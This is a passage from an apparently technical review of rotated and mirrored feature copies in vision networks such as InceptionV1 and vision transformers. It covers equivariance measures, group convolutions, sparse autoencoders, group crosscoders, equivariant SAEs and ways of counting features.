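The evidence on self-supervised models is also indirect. Bökman and Kahl tested four self-supervised versions of ResNet-50 and found relative accuracy losses of 8% to 17% after merging, compared with 4% to 5% for the two supervised versions. This surprised them, because self-supervised training rewards a network for treating an image and its mirror image alike. Three of the four did have more consistent outputs than either supervised network, so consistent outputs don't guarantee a clean set of mirrored copies inside the network. Part of the loss could also come from the matching method, which sometimes paired the wrong neurons even in networks with known twins.

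Several papers from 2026 examine newer models, but they don't look for copies:

- *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the overall feature vectors of images before and after rotation. The similarity fell with the angle for every model. It fell most steeply for DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. This is a test of invariance, and a perfectly equivariant model could fail it.
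- Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured how well the spatial pattern of activations survives a transformation. In a ResNet-18, their equivariance score started at about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while invariance rose. But Schlesinger and colleagues found that this score treats information as lost if a rotation moves it from one channel to another, as happens with rotated copies.
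- Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids specifying how activations should change. They list how similar each pair of images is according to a layer's activations, make the same list for the rotated images, and compare the two lists. Swapping neurons leaves all the similarities unchanged, but so does rotating the axes of activation space, so a perfect score is compatible with copies and also with their absence.

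Researchers have done little testing for rotated copies in the vision transformers and self-supervised models now in wide use. The results for InceptionV1 probably extend to the early layers of other convolutional classifiers, but there is much less reason to think they extend to transformers and self-supervised models.

### From shifted copies to rotated copies

The architecture of convolutional networks offers one explanation for the copies, which is easiest to see by comparison with fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every neuron has its own weight for every pixel and computes $y_j=\sum_q w_j(q)\,x(q)$. A neuron that detects a curve in the top left corner can't detect the same curve anywhere else. To respond in the same way to a curve shifted by $t$, the network needs another neuron with weights $w_{j'}(q)=w_j(q-t)$, which training has to find separately. A fully connected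 network that treats all positions alike would therefore contain many shifted copies.

A convolutional layer applies one filter $\psi$ at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate copy for each position. On a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, detecting one pattern everywhere takes 784 fully connected neurons with 614,656 weights in total. A convolutional layer with a 5 by 5 filter needs 25 weights, and researchers count it as one neuron instead of 784.

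Ordinary convolution shares weights across positions but not across orientations, so rotated copies are in the same situation as shifted copies in a fully connected network. If a pattern is useful at several orientations, training must learn a filter for each of them. The group convolutions of Cohen and Welling extend the sharing to rotations. For quarter turns, the first layer stores a single filter and computes

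$$y(p,r)=\sum_q \psi\big(r^{-1}(q-p)\big)\,x(q)$$

for every position $p$ and each of the four rotations $r$. If we rotate the image by $s$, the layer's new output at $(p,r)$ equals its old output at $(s^{-1}p,\ s^{-1}r)$. The four maps rotate and exchange places, which is how an ideal family of copies would behave. In later layers, the input also has an orientation $r'$, and the layer computes

$$z(p,r)=\sum_{r'}\sum_q \psi\big(r^{-1}(q-p),\ r^{-1}r'\big)\,y(q,r').$$

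By design, these weights follow exactly the rotation rule that InceptionV1's weights follow approximately after training.

The copies are still present in the activations of such a network, but the network no longer has to learn each one separately. In Bökman and Kahl's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network with mirrored twins built in had 4.61 million parameters and 89.9% accuracy, while the ordinary version had 9.23 million parameters and 90.1% accuracy. Sharing works only for copies that belong to the chosen group, so a network built for quarter turns would still have to learn a separate filter for a pattern at 45 degrees.

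Researchers have recently built the same symmetries into transformers. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) does this in the attention layers and the step that converts patches into vectors. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) builds in quarter turns and reflections, a group of eight transformations. It uses equivalent coordinates in which some values stay fixed, some change sign and others rotate in a plane, instead of storing eight copies of each feature. A linear layer in these coordinates has an eighth of the usual parameters. The largest models matched the accuracy of ordinary transformers on ImageNet with 40% less computation. Transformers can therefore do well with these symmetries built in, but these results don't show whether ordinary transformers learn them.

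### Images, augmentation and capacity

The lack of sharing explains why a network would need copies to detect the same pattern at many orientations. Detecting rotated patterns is probably useful because natural images repeat their small patterns at different orientations. Nordström and colleagues point out that edges, corners and textures occur in many orientations and mirrored forms. The digit experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues supports this. They trained one network on upright digits and others on digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees, and rotation equivariance was about the same across the networks until the late layers. An upright digit already contains strokes in many directions, which may be enough to produce rotated stroke detectors.

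Bökman and Kahl offer a more formal argument for mirrored copies. Flipping all of a network's filters at the start of training, then training it on flipped images in the same order, mirrors every step of the original run and produces the original trained network with flipped filters. If flipped images are as common as unflipped ones, the two runs are equally likely. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that most networks trained on the same data are nearly the same except for the order of their neurons. If so, the flipped network is a reordering of the original, so the original contains a mirrored copy of each filter that isn't symmetric.

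The argument also applies to quarter turns, but only if rotated images are as common as upright ones. That is roughly true of small patches but clearly not of whole scenes, which photographs rarely show sideways or upside down. Mirror images of whole scenes, however, are usually as plausible as the originals. This would fit the pattern in InceptionV1, where rotated copies are prominent in the early layers and mirror pairs become common later.

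Data augmentation, which adds transformed versions of the training images, makes the data even more symmetric. It seems to have a modest effect on copies when the images are already nearly symmetric. In Bökman and Kahl's CIFAR-10 networks, the GCNN barrier was 5.0% without mirrored training images and 4.0% with them. When Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, the equivariance score in its deeper layers rose from about 0.45 to 0.62. Schlesinger and colleagues found that augmentation increased their measure in the final layer on most tasks and architectures, including vision transformers, but not for the task of colouring black-and-white images.

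Augmentation gives an exact guarantee only for the average of many networks. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this for networks of any width, extending an earlier result for infinitely wide ones. For a classifier $\Phi_A$ with weights $A$, the proof uses the identity

$$\Phi_A(gx)=\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x).$$

In a convolutional network, $g^{-1}A$ is the same set of weights with every filter rotated by the inverse of $g$. The usual random starting weights make $A$ and $g^{-1}A$ equally likely, and training on images in all orientations keeps them equally likely. Every network that favours one orientation therefore has an equally likely counterpart that favours another, so the preferences cancel when averaged over networks. This requires filters whose shape allows the rotation, such as squares.

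The theorem does not require individual networks to be equivariant or to contain rotated copies of features. One network could detect a feature in a single orientation, while others in the ensemble detect it in the remaining orientations. The ensemble average is equivariant even before training, when no network has learned any features.

The role of capacity is less clear. Bruintjes and colleagues trained networks of four widths, found more equivariance in the intermediate layers of the narrower ones, and suggested that equivariant features arise from a need to compress information. But they measured equivariance to shifts, which a convolutional network can achieve without extra neurons. Rotated copies take up neurons, so a shortage of neurons could just as well discourage them. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which equivariance makes a small network less accurate. If an important feature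 appears in several orientations in every image, a detector for one orientation is enough to find it, and the network can use its other neurons for different patterns.

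## Rotated copies that no single neuron represents

If a network stores features in superposition, some rotated copies will lie along directions that combine several neurons, and a search through individual neurons will miss them. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for copies along these directions. The rotation test stays the same, except that $r_i(\theta)$ is the activation of latent $i$ rather than neuron $i$. The result is less direct because latents come from a second training run rather than from the network itself, and the researcher chooses that run's dictionary size and sparsity penalty.

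### The missing curve detectors

In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers of InceptionV1 that the Circuits researchers had catalogued by hand. The dictionaries had twice as many latents as inputs in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. The L1 penalty $\lambda$ ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Gorton sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained on about 5 billion of them, counting repeats.

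Gorton reduced the computation in two ways. First, most positions in a photograph, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Second, from mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches. For mixed3b, Gorton trained the SAE only on the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

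To interpret a latent, Gorton looked at its feature visualization and at photographs from ten bands of activation, from weak to strong, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading. For curve detectors, Gorton also repeated the Circuits test with artificial curves of many orientations and radii, and plotted the responses in standard deviations. Gorton gives no numerical cutoff for calling a latent a curve detector.

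Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the family of ten by responding to orientations that no curve neuron covers. Gorton plots only some of the new detectors and gives no total, so the paper doesn't establish how many members the family has or whether it is now complete.

The SAEs also split neurons with mixed responses. The clearest example is neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors. The SAE represented it mainly with three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the single curve latents rose.

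We would expect this if the network has two separate curve features that share a neuron. A latent for the shared part responds to both curves, so the SAE needs a second latent to specify which curve is present. Under a heavier penalty, that pair adds more to the loss than a single latent for each curve would. But the same experiment shows that the list of latents depends on $\lambda$, and nothing in the network determines which value of $\lambda$ is right.

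The SAE split other neurons in similar ways. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same orientation. The Circuits researchers couldn't classify one neuron in the second layer. The SAE split it into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast, and for complex striped patterns.

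Gorton calls the work, published at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, a very early report. It presents these cases as examples and doesn't try to show systematically that they are typical. In an appendix, Gorton revises one of the assumptions. An SAE trained on all the branches of mixed3b had no latent that lay entirely on the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latents had about 80% of their positive weight there, and these were disproportionately curve detectors. Training on one branch was therefore a reasonable way to find curve detectors, but it would miss features spread across branches.

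Other SAE work on InceptionV1 has followed up on branches rather than rotation. In *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found that similar features tend to occur in branches with the same filter size from one layer to the next.

### Oriented latents in vision transformers

SAEs are particularly useful for vision transformers because the activation vectors that pass between their blocks have no privileged basis. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes TopK SAEs trained on every layer of three transformers: a supervised classifier, the image-and-text model CLIP, and DINOv2. The researchers labelled 6,600 latents by hand. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged latents more interpretable than neurons in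 every layer.

The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of the supervised transformer. They plotted tuning curves as the Circuits researchers had, and found that each latent responded consistently to one angle and that together the latents spanned all angles. Because the SAE had no information about rotation, this is better evidence of rotated copies in a transformer than the earlier measurements, which compared activations entry by entry. It is still a case study of one layer in one model. Some early features in the same network also depend strongly on position. For example, one latent detects L-shaped corners only when the corner fits inside a single image patch.

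Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested a wider range of transformers with gratings, which are artificial patches of parallel stripes. They used 36 orientations between 0 and 180 degrees, five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes. For each latent they averaged the activation over the image, subtracted the lowest response from the tuning curve to get $\tilde r(\theta)$, and computed an orientation selectivity index,

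$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)} .$$

The index is 0 for a latent with no preferred orientation and 1 for a latent that responds at only one. The exponent includes a factor of 2 because stripes look the same after a half turn.

A latent can score above 0 by chance, especially because the researchers used whichever stripe width gave it the highest index. They therefore shuffled the orientation labels many times, picked the best stripe width each time, and counted a latent as selective only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores were as high as the real one. In networks trained by five different methods, selective latents were most common in the early layers. Their tuning curves typically fell to half their height within 15 to 40 degrees of the peak, similar to those of neurons in the primary visual cortex.

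The shuffling rules out noise, but a latent can pass the test with a very weak preference. Because the index subtracts the lowest response, a latent whose activation varies smoothly between 99 and 101 gets the same score as one that varies between 0 and 2. The test also doesn't compare latents with one another, so two selective latents could prefer different stripe widths and not be rotated copies. Mohan and colleagues show that orientation affects many latents in transformers, but not how many of them form families.

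### The curve manifold

As SAEs add more curve detectors between the known ones, it becomes less clear that the detectors are separate features. They may be samples from what Chris Olah describes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as a feature manifold, in this case a closed loop in activation space along which orientation varies continuously. Each point on the manifold, scaled by intensity, behaves like an ordinary feature with its own direction. There are infinitely many such directions, and none is privileged. Olah suggests that continuity is a reason to treat the whole manifold as one feature. For example, if a language model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence that it represents the week continuously.

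The first evidence that curve latents in InceptionV1 form a manifold was informal. Gorton (2024) mentions it in parentheses in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* and cites only Gorton's own post on X. Social media posts are not peer reviewed and usually leave out the methods a reader would need to check the result.

In 2026, *Structuring Sparsity* used a variant of the SAE that learns small groups of directions instead of single ones, and formally claimed that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous curve manifold. In this account, the network has one representation of curves, and each detector measures how close a curve's orientation is to the detector's own. The paper describes the manifold as previously undiscovered, although Gorton had pointed to evidence for it two years earlier.

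Let $\gamma(\theta)$ be the activation vector that the network produces for an artificial curve at orientation $\theta$. A convolutional network with ReLUs is a continuous function of its input, so $\gamma(\theta)$ must trace a closed loop as we turn the drawing smoothly through a full circle. This would be true even if the network had random weights, so continuity alone is weak evidence. The loop becomes informative if it lies in a few dimensions, $\gamma(\theta)$ changes at a fairly even rate, and no orientation is special. The ten curve neurons are sensitive to tiny changes in orientation, so the loop may be rougher than their smooth tuning curves suggest.

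We also can't tell from a ring of evenly spaced latents whether they are separate features or points on a continuous curve. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a plain circle covered it with many latents, even though the data contained no separate directions. The same ambiguity occurs in language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten latents in a language model that track the number of characters in a line. They likened these latents to curve detectors and described them both as separate features and as points on a curve.

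### Group crosscoders

An ordinary SAE learns each rotated copy as a separate latent, so a researcher has to group the copies into families afterwards. Gorton automated this step by adapting the crosscoder, a type of SAE that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A standard crosscoder uses one code to rebuild the activations of several layers or models, while Gorton's group crosscoder uses one code to rebuild a single layer's activations for several transformed versions of an image.

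Gorton used the 16 rotations of an image by multiples of 22.5 degrees, together with the 16 mirror images of those rotations. These 32 transformations form a group, known as a dihedral group. The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply all 32 transformations to a photograph, run each version through InceptionV1, and record the activations in mixed3b.
2. Choose ten positions in the original photograph, favouring those with large activations, and find the corresponding positions in every transformed version. The positions must lie within a circle, so that they stay away from the edges when the image turns.
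3. For each position, stack the 32 activation vectors into one long vector with 32 blocks.
4. Train the crosscoder to predict the whole stack from the block for the untransformed image alone.

Let $h_g$ be the activation vector for the image transformed by $g$, and $h_e$ the vector for the untransformed image. The crosscoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h_e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_g = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\,g} + b^{\,g},$$

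so each latent $i$ has 32 decoder blocks $d_i^{\,g}$, one for each transformation. Training minimises the average over positions of

$$\sum_{g} \lVert h_g - \hat h_g\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the full stack of 32 blocks for latent $i$. Multiplying $z_i$ by the length of $d_i$ does the same job as fixing the length of each direction in an ordinary SAE. Gorton set $\lambda$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ and went through the data once.

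A latent's blocks describe how the layer responds as the latent's pattern rotates. Suppose latent $i$ detects a curve at 0 degrees. Its first block contains the layer's response to that curve, its second the response to the curve at 22.5 degrees, its third the response at 45 degrees, and so on. A latent $j$ that detects the same curve at 22.5 degrees starts one step further along this sequence, so its blocks are latent $i$'s shifted by one place. If latent $j$ instead detects the curve's mirror image, the 16 rotation blocks swap places with the 16 reflection blocks, and one of the two sequences reverses its order.

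To find copies, Gorton therefore shifts the blocks of one latent in every way the group allows and takes the best match with the other:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g\in G}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g\cdot d_j\big).$$

Here $g\cdot d_j$ is the decoder vector after the shift, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Exact copies have $S_{ij}=1$ if their orientations differ by a multiple of 22.5 degrees. Otherwise the best shift leaves a mismatch of up to 11.25 degrees, which lowers the score slightly.

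Gorton used these similarities to lay out the latents on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together. The latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had proposed for mixed3b. Some clusters were also ordered internally, such as the cluster of divots and corners, which ran from angular shapes to curved ones. When Gorton laid out the latents of an ordinary SAE trained on the same layer, families such as the curve detectors had internal structure, but the boundaries between families were much less obvious.

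This comparison changes both the training method and the similarity measure. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which may be low between a vertical curve and a horizontal curve. The clearer clusters could therefore come from the crosscoder's training, from taking the maximum over the group, or from both. Gorton gives no numerical measure of how well either set of clusters matches the earlier families, and UMAP can make clusters look more separate than they are.

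A latent's blocks show how much symmetry its pattern has. If the pattern looks the same after a certain rotation, the blocks that differ by that rotation should be nearly identical. Gorton compared every pair of blocks in three latents with progressively less curvature. The curve detector's blocks matched again only after 360 degrees, while the line detector's matched after 180 degrees, or eight steps. The Circuits researchers had found the same contrast in single neurons. This result is more informative than the existence of the clusters, because the crosscoder's design specifies the rotations but not which of them leave a given latent unchanged.

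### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

A group crosscoder still has a separate latent for each orientation of a pattern, and its decoder grows with the number of transformations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design with one latent for the whole family. They assume that a linear map $\rho(g)$ describes how the activations change when the input changes, so that

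$$h(gx) = \rho(g)\,h(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,d_i .$$

The coefficients $z_i$ stay the same when the image turns, and the directions $d_i$ turn together.

They train the two parts separately. The first is an SAE that should give the same code for every rotated version of an image and rebuild the activation vector of one reference version. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the simplest of their three losses is

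$$\lVert h(x) - D(E(h(gx)))\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the reference version. The other two losses rebuild only the reference version and add a penalty when the rotated version produces a different code, in one case, or a different reconstruction, in the other. The second part is a matrix $M$ that predicts the effect of one quarter turn on the activations, so that $M^2$ predicts a half turn. If the group includes flips, they learn a second matrix.

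To test the linear assumption, they compared the predictions of $M$ with a baseline that assumes the activations don't change. The table gives the $R^2$ scores of both for quarter turns, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the baseline's error that $M$ removes.

| Network | $R^2$ with $M$ | $R^2$ with no change | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
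| Small convolutional autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy image encoder | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood cell image encoder | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The linear map is almost perfect for the two small networks that Erdogan and Lucic trained. For the three large pretrained networks, most of the high score comes from activations that hardly change, and the map explains about one to two thirds of the rest. So the assumption holds only partly in the networks researchers most want to interpret.

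They next built a toy problem with known features. The data had 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 features, and rotating the input applied a fixed matrix to every feature. When there were many features, the equivariant SAEs matched the true directions better than ordinary SAEs did, even though they reconstructed the data less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs learn directions that help reconstruct many different inputs but don't correspond to any true feature. But in a version with randomly chosen reference orientations, the average cosine between the equivariant SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.73 to 0.88. With 32 features, the best single latent detected a feature with an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

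For the drawn shapes, the researchers trained classifiers on the SAE reconstructions to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a particular shape or contained it at a particular orientation. In the setting with quarter turns, eight active latents and reconstructions from 16 selected latents, the equivariant SAEs had an average F1 score of 0.87 for detecting a shape, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary SAE of the same size and 0.83 for one four times as large. For questions about a shape at a given orientation, the equivariant SAEs scored 0.89 and both ordinary SAEs 0.81. With flips included, however, the larger ordinary SAE did better on questions about a shape at a given position, scoring 0.64 compared with at most 0.60 for the equivariant versions.

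The results for orientation need some caution. The code of an equivariant SAE is nearly the same for all rotations of an image, so the rotation can't be determined from it. The researchers have to supply this information by applying $M$ the right number of times, which requires knowing how far the image has turned. Ordinary SAEs are used without this information, which may explain why the gap was so large when the reconstruction used a single latent: about 0.45 for the equivariant SAEs and less than 0.10 for the ordinary ones.

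The tests on photographs avoid this problem, because the classifiers used only the codes and the labels didn't depend on orientation. The equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers for four classes of galaxy and for 18 types of blood cell, though their reconstructions were again worse. But a code that doesn't depend on orientation is well suited to such labels. Erdogan and Lucic show that building in the symmetry can make a dictionary more useful for these tasks, but not that the network itself organises its features into rotating families.

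### Symmetry that the method supplies

Both methods are designed around rotation, so they may find rotated families whether or not the network has them. We can work out how far this is true for the group crosscoder. Its target for an image $x$ is the stack of vectors $f(kx)$ for every transformation $k$ in the group. For the rotated image $gx$, the stack contains $f(kgx)$. Since $kg$ is also in the group, rotating the image only reorders the vectors in the target. This holds for any function $f$, including a network with random weights.

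The crosscoder can still fail to find a family, because it computes its code only from the untransformed image. If a layer responded only to curves at one orientation, the code would contain no information about the other curves, and the crosscoder couldn't learn latents for them. A cluster of rotated latents therefore shows that the layer retains information about the pattern at several orientations. But a layer can retain that information without learning a detector for each orientation, and even random filters usually retain much of it.

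Erdogan and Lucic raise a related concern that the crosscoder is invariant by construction, since during training it takes only the untransformed images as input. Their toy problem has a similar limitation, because they generated its features according to the hypothesis behind their method. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works when the hypothesis is true, not whether the hypothesis is true of real networks.

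The best available controls are methods with no built-in rotations. Gorton's first SAEs and the transformer SAEs both produced curve detectors at many orientations from ordinary training. The group-of-directions method in *Structuring Sparsity* assumes that features can have several dimensions, but not that those dimensions correspond to orientation. These results make it unlikely that the curve family is only a product of the crosscoder's design. They offer less support for the crosscoder's other clusters, for which the main evidence is their resemblance to families that people had sorted by eye.

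A more direct and fairly simple control would be to train a group crosscoder on an untrained copy of InceptionV1, or to scramble the order of the transformations separately for each image, and check whether the clusters disappear. Gorton reports neither test, but does describe an earlier approach that could separate the effect of the training from the effect of the similarity measure. This approach records the activations of an ordinary SAE's latents on every transformed version of many images, then compares the latents under all possible shifts. Gorton didn't publish the results, and moved to crosscoders because the records became very long and hard to analyse.

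## How copies change the count of features

Researchers can count the features in a family of rotated copies in at least four ways. They can count:

- directions, meaning the separate neurons or latents;
- orbits under a chosen group of transformations;
- dimensions, meaning how many perpendicular directions it takes to contain all the activation vectors the family produces;
- feature manifolds.

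Every count is one for a feature with one fixed direction and no copies, but the counts differ when a feature has rotated copies. A sparse autoencoder can then find many more directions without finding any new pattern.

### Ten neurons around a circle

A simplified example makes the differences concrete. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are not measurements of InceptionV1. Suppose a layer has ten neurons whose preferred orientations $\theta_i$ are 36 degrees apart, and neuron $i$ responds to a curve at orientation $\theta$ with

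$$r_i(\theta)=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_i)\big).$$

We show the layer a curve at each of the ten preferred orientations and write the responses in a 10 by 10 matrix. Each row contains one entry of 1, two of 0.809, two of 0.309 and five zeros.

There are ten directions, one per neuron, and they form one orbit under rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. If the curve turns smoothly through 360 degrees, the activation vector traces one manifold, a closed loop that bends through several dimensions.

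The number of dimensions takes more work. Each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place, so the matrix splits into waves around the ring of neurons. It multiplies a wave with $m$ cycles by

$$\lambda_m = 1 + 2\cos 36^\circ\cos(36^\circ m) + 2\cos 72^\circ\cos(72^\circ m).$$

For $m$ from 0 to 5, this gives 3.236, 2.5, 1, 0, −0.118 and 0. The constant wave ($m=0$) adds one dimension, and the waves with one, two and four cycles add two each, one for the sine and one for the cosine. The matrix therefore has rank 7, so its columns span seven dimensions.

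Those seven dimensions differ greatly in size. The squared entries of the matrix add up to 25, of which the constant wave contributes 10.47, the one-cycle waves 12.5, the two-cycle waves 2, and the four-cycle waves only 0.03. Five dimensions account for about 99.9% of the total, so a researcher who ignores very small components would report five instead of seven. Subtracting the average activation vector first, as principal component analysis does, would also remove the constant wave and leave four.

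The number of dimensions also depends on how narrowly the neurons are tuned. Suppose each neuron instead responds with 1 at its own orientation, 0.5 at the two neighbouring orientations and 0 at the rest. This is probably closer to the real curve detectors, which each cover about 90 degrees. The rank rises to 9, and the five largest dimensions carry only 93% of the squared size, but there are still ten directions, one orbit and one loop.

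The number of orbits depends on which group we choose. If we allowed only half turns, the same ten neurons would form five orbits of two.

### Symmetric patterns have fewer copies

A general formula gives the size of a pattern's orbit. For a finite group of transformations,

$$\text{number of copies} = \frac{\text{number of transformations in the group}}{\text{number that leave the pattern unchanged}}.$$

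This holds because two transformations produce the same copy exactly when they differ by a symmetry of the pattern. If a pattern has two symmetries, every copy appears twice as we go through the group. The table applies the formula to the 16 rotations by multiples of 22.5 degrees.

| Pattern | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Distinct copies |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 (no rotation) | 16 |
| Line | 2 (0° and 180°) | 8 |
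| Hatching | 4 (multiples of 90°) | 4 |
| Circle | 16 (all) | 1 |

A layer with all of these copies would have 29 features if we count directions, or four if we count orbits. More than half of the 29 would be curve detectors, because a curve has less symmetry than the other patterns. So a family's share of the neurons is a poor guide to how important its pattern is to the network.

The formula can also be used to find duplicates in networks that have copies built in. In the network that Olah and colleagues built with sets of 16 rotated copies, the set for a perfectly symmetric line detector would contain only eight different filters.

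Adding mirror images to the group doubles it to 32 transformations. A simple arc is its own mirror image, so two of the 32 transformations leave it unchanged and it still has 16 copies. An S-shaped curve looks the same after a half turn, so it has eight rotated copies, and its mirror image has another eight. These form two orbits under rotation alone, but a single orbit of 16 if the group includes reflections.

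The colour-contrast neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to opposite hues on the two sides of a patch. Olah and colleagues point out that rotating the hue by 180 degrees around the colour wheel swaps the two colours, as does rotating the patch by 180 degrees. Doing both therefore leaves the colours where they started.

With 16 hues and 16 orientations, there are 256 combinations. Each pattern appears twice among them, because a half turn in both hue and orientation leaves it unchanged. The family therefore has $256/2=128$ distinct features, and a researcher who treated hue and orientation as independent labels would list each one twice. In the continuous version, the features form one surface with two coordinates, hue and orientation.

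A spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue looks the same at all 16 rotations, so for the neurons that detect such spots, the same 256 settings give only 16 features, one for each hue.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides up its latents

A researcher sets the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder by choosing the dictionary size, and training divides the latents among the features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modelled this division in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapting Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity.

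Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and $n_i$ the number of latents the SAE devotes to it. $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on that feature when it is present, including both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The researchers assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its direction lies in the subspace of that feature, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The losses then simply add up, and training an SAE with $N$ latents amounts to the problem

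$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

The researchers acknowledge that real features violate these assumptions. Taken literally, the last one rules out superposition.

The simplest case is a set of features that are either present at full strength or absent. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss, and a feature with one latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. An SAE with $N$ latents therefore does best by giving one to each of the $N$ most common features. The number of features that receive at least one latent is then $D(N)=N$, so counting latents is the same as counting features.

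Extra latents may keep reducing the loss on a feature manifold by covering it more finely, which is called tiling. The researchers model the loss on feature $i$ with $n_i$ latents as $L_i(n_i)=n_i^{-\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly and many latents remain useful. The researchers also assume that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so features quickly become very rare when $\alpha$ is large.

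At the best allocation, no exchange of latents between features can reduce the loss. One more latent must therefore bring the same benefit everywhere, which means that $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ has the same value for every feature. Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i=\kappa\, i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on $N$. The last feature to be discovered has about one latent, so $D\approx\kappa^{1/\gamma}$. Adding up all the latents gives $N\approx\kappa\sum_{i\le D} i^{-\gamma}$. There are two cases:

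- If $\alpha<\beta$, then $\gamma<1$ and the sum keeps growing, roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting $\kappa=D^{\gamma}$ gives $D\approx(1-\gamma)N$. The number of discovered features grows in proportion to the number of latents.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, then $\gamma>1$ and the sum approaches a fixed value however many features there are. So $\kappa$ is proportional to $N$, and

$$D(N)\propto N^{1/\gamma}=N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

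The exponent in the second case is below 1, so the fraction of latents that add new features shrinks towards zero as the number of latents grows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features.

This doesn't show in the loss, which falls as a smooth power law in both cases, as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the first and $N^{-\beta}$ in the second. A larger SAE can thus reconstruct activations steadily better while most of its new latents subdivide manifolds it had already covered.

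A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a numerical simulation with $\alpha=0.5$, the researchers made only the most common feature a manifold and let one latent fully capture each of the others. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

We can check the size of this effect by equating the benefit of one more latent on the manifold with that of discovering one more feature, which gives $\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)}=D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With $\beta=0.05$ and $n$ equal to 97 million, $D$ is about 2.9 million. The simulation solves the allocation problem without training an SAE, so it shows what the model implies, not what happens in practice.

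### When tiling reduces the loss

The researchers then trained small SAEs, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, on points from a circle in two dimensions. Four latents, one in each direction along the two axes, are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly. But SAEs with 8 and 24 latents reached a slightly lower total loss, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

The L1 penalty explains this. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a circle of radius 1 exactly, using $n$ evenly spaced directions and combining the two nearest ones for each point. The average sum of its activations is

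$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.273 for four latents, 1.055 for eight and 1.006 for 24. It can never fall below 1, so most of the saving comes early. More latents make the code cheaper by placing a direction close to every point, even though they add nothing to the accuracy.

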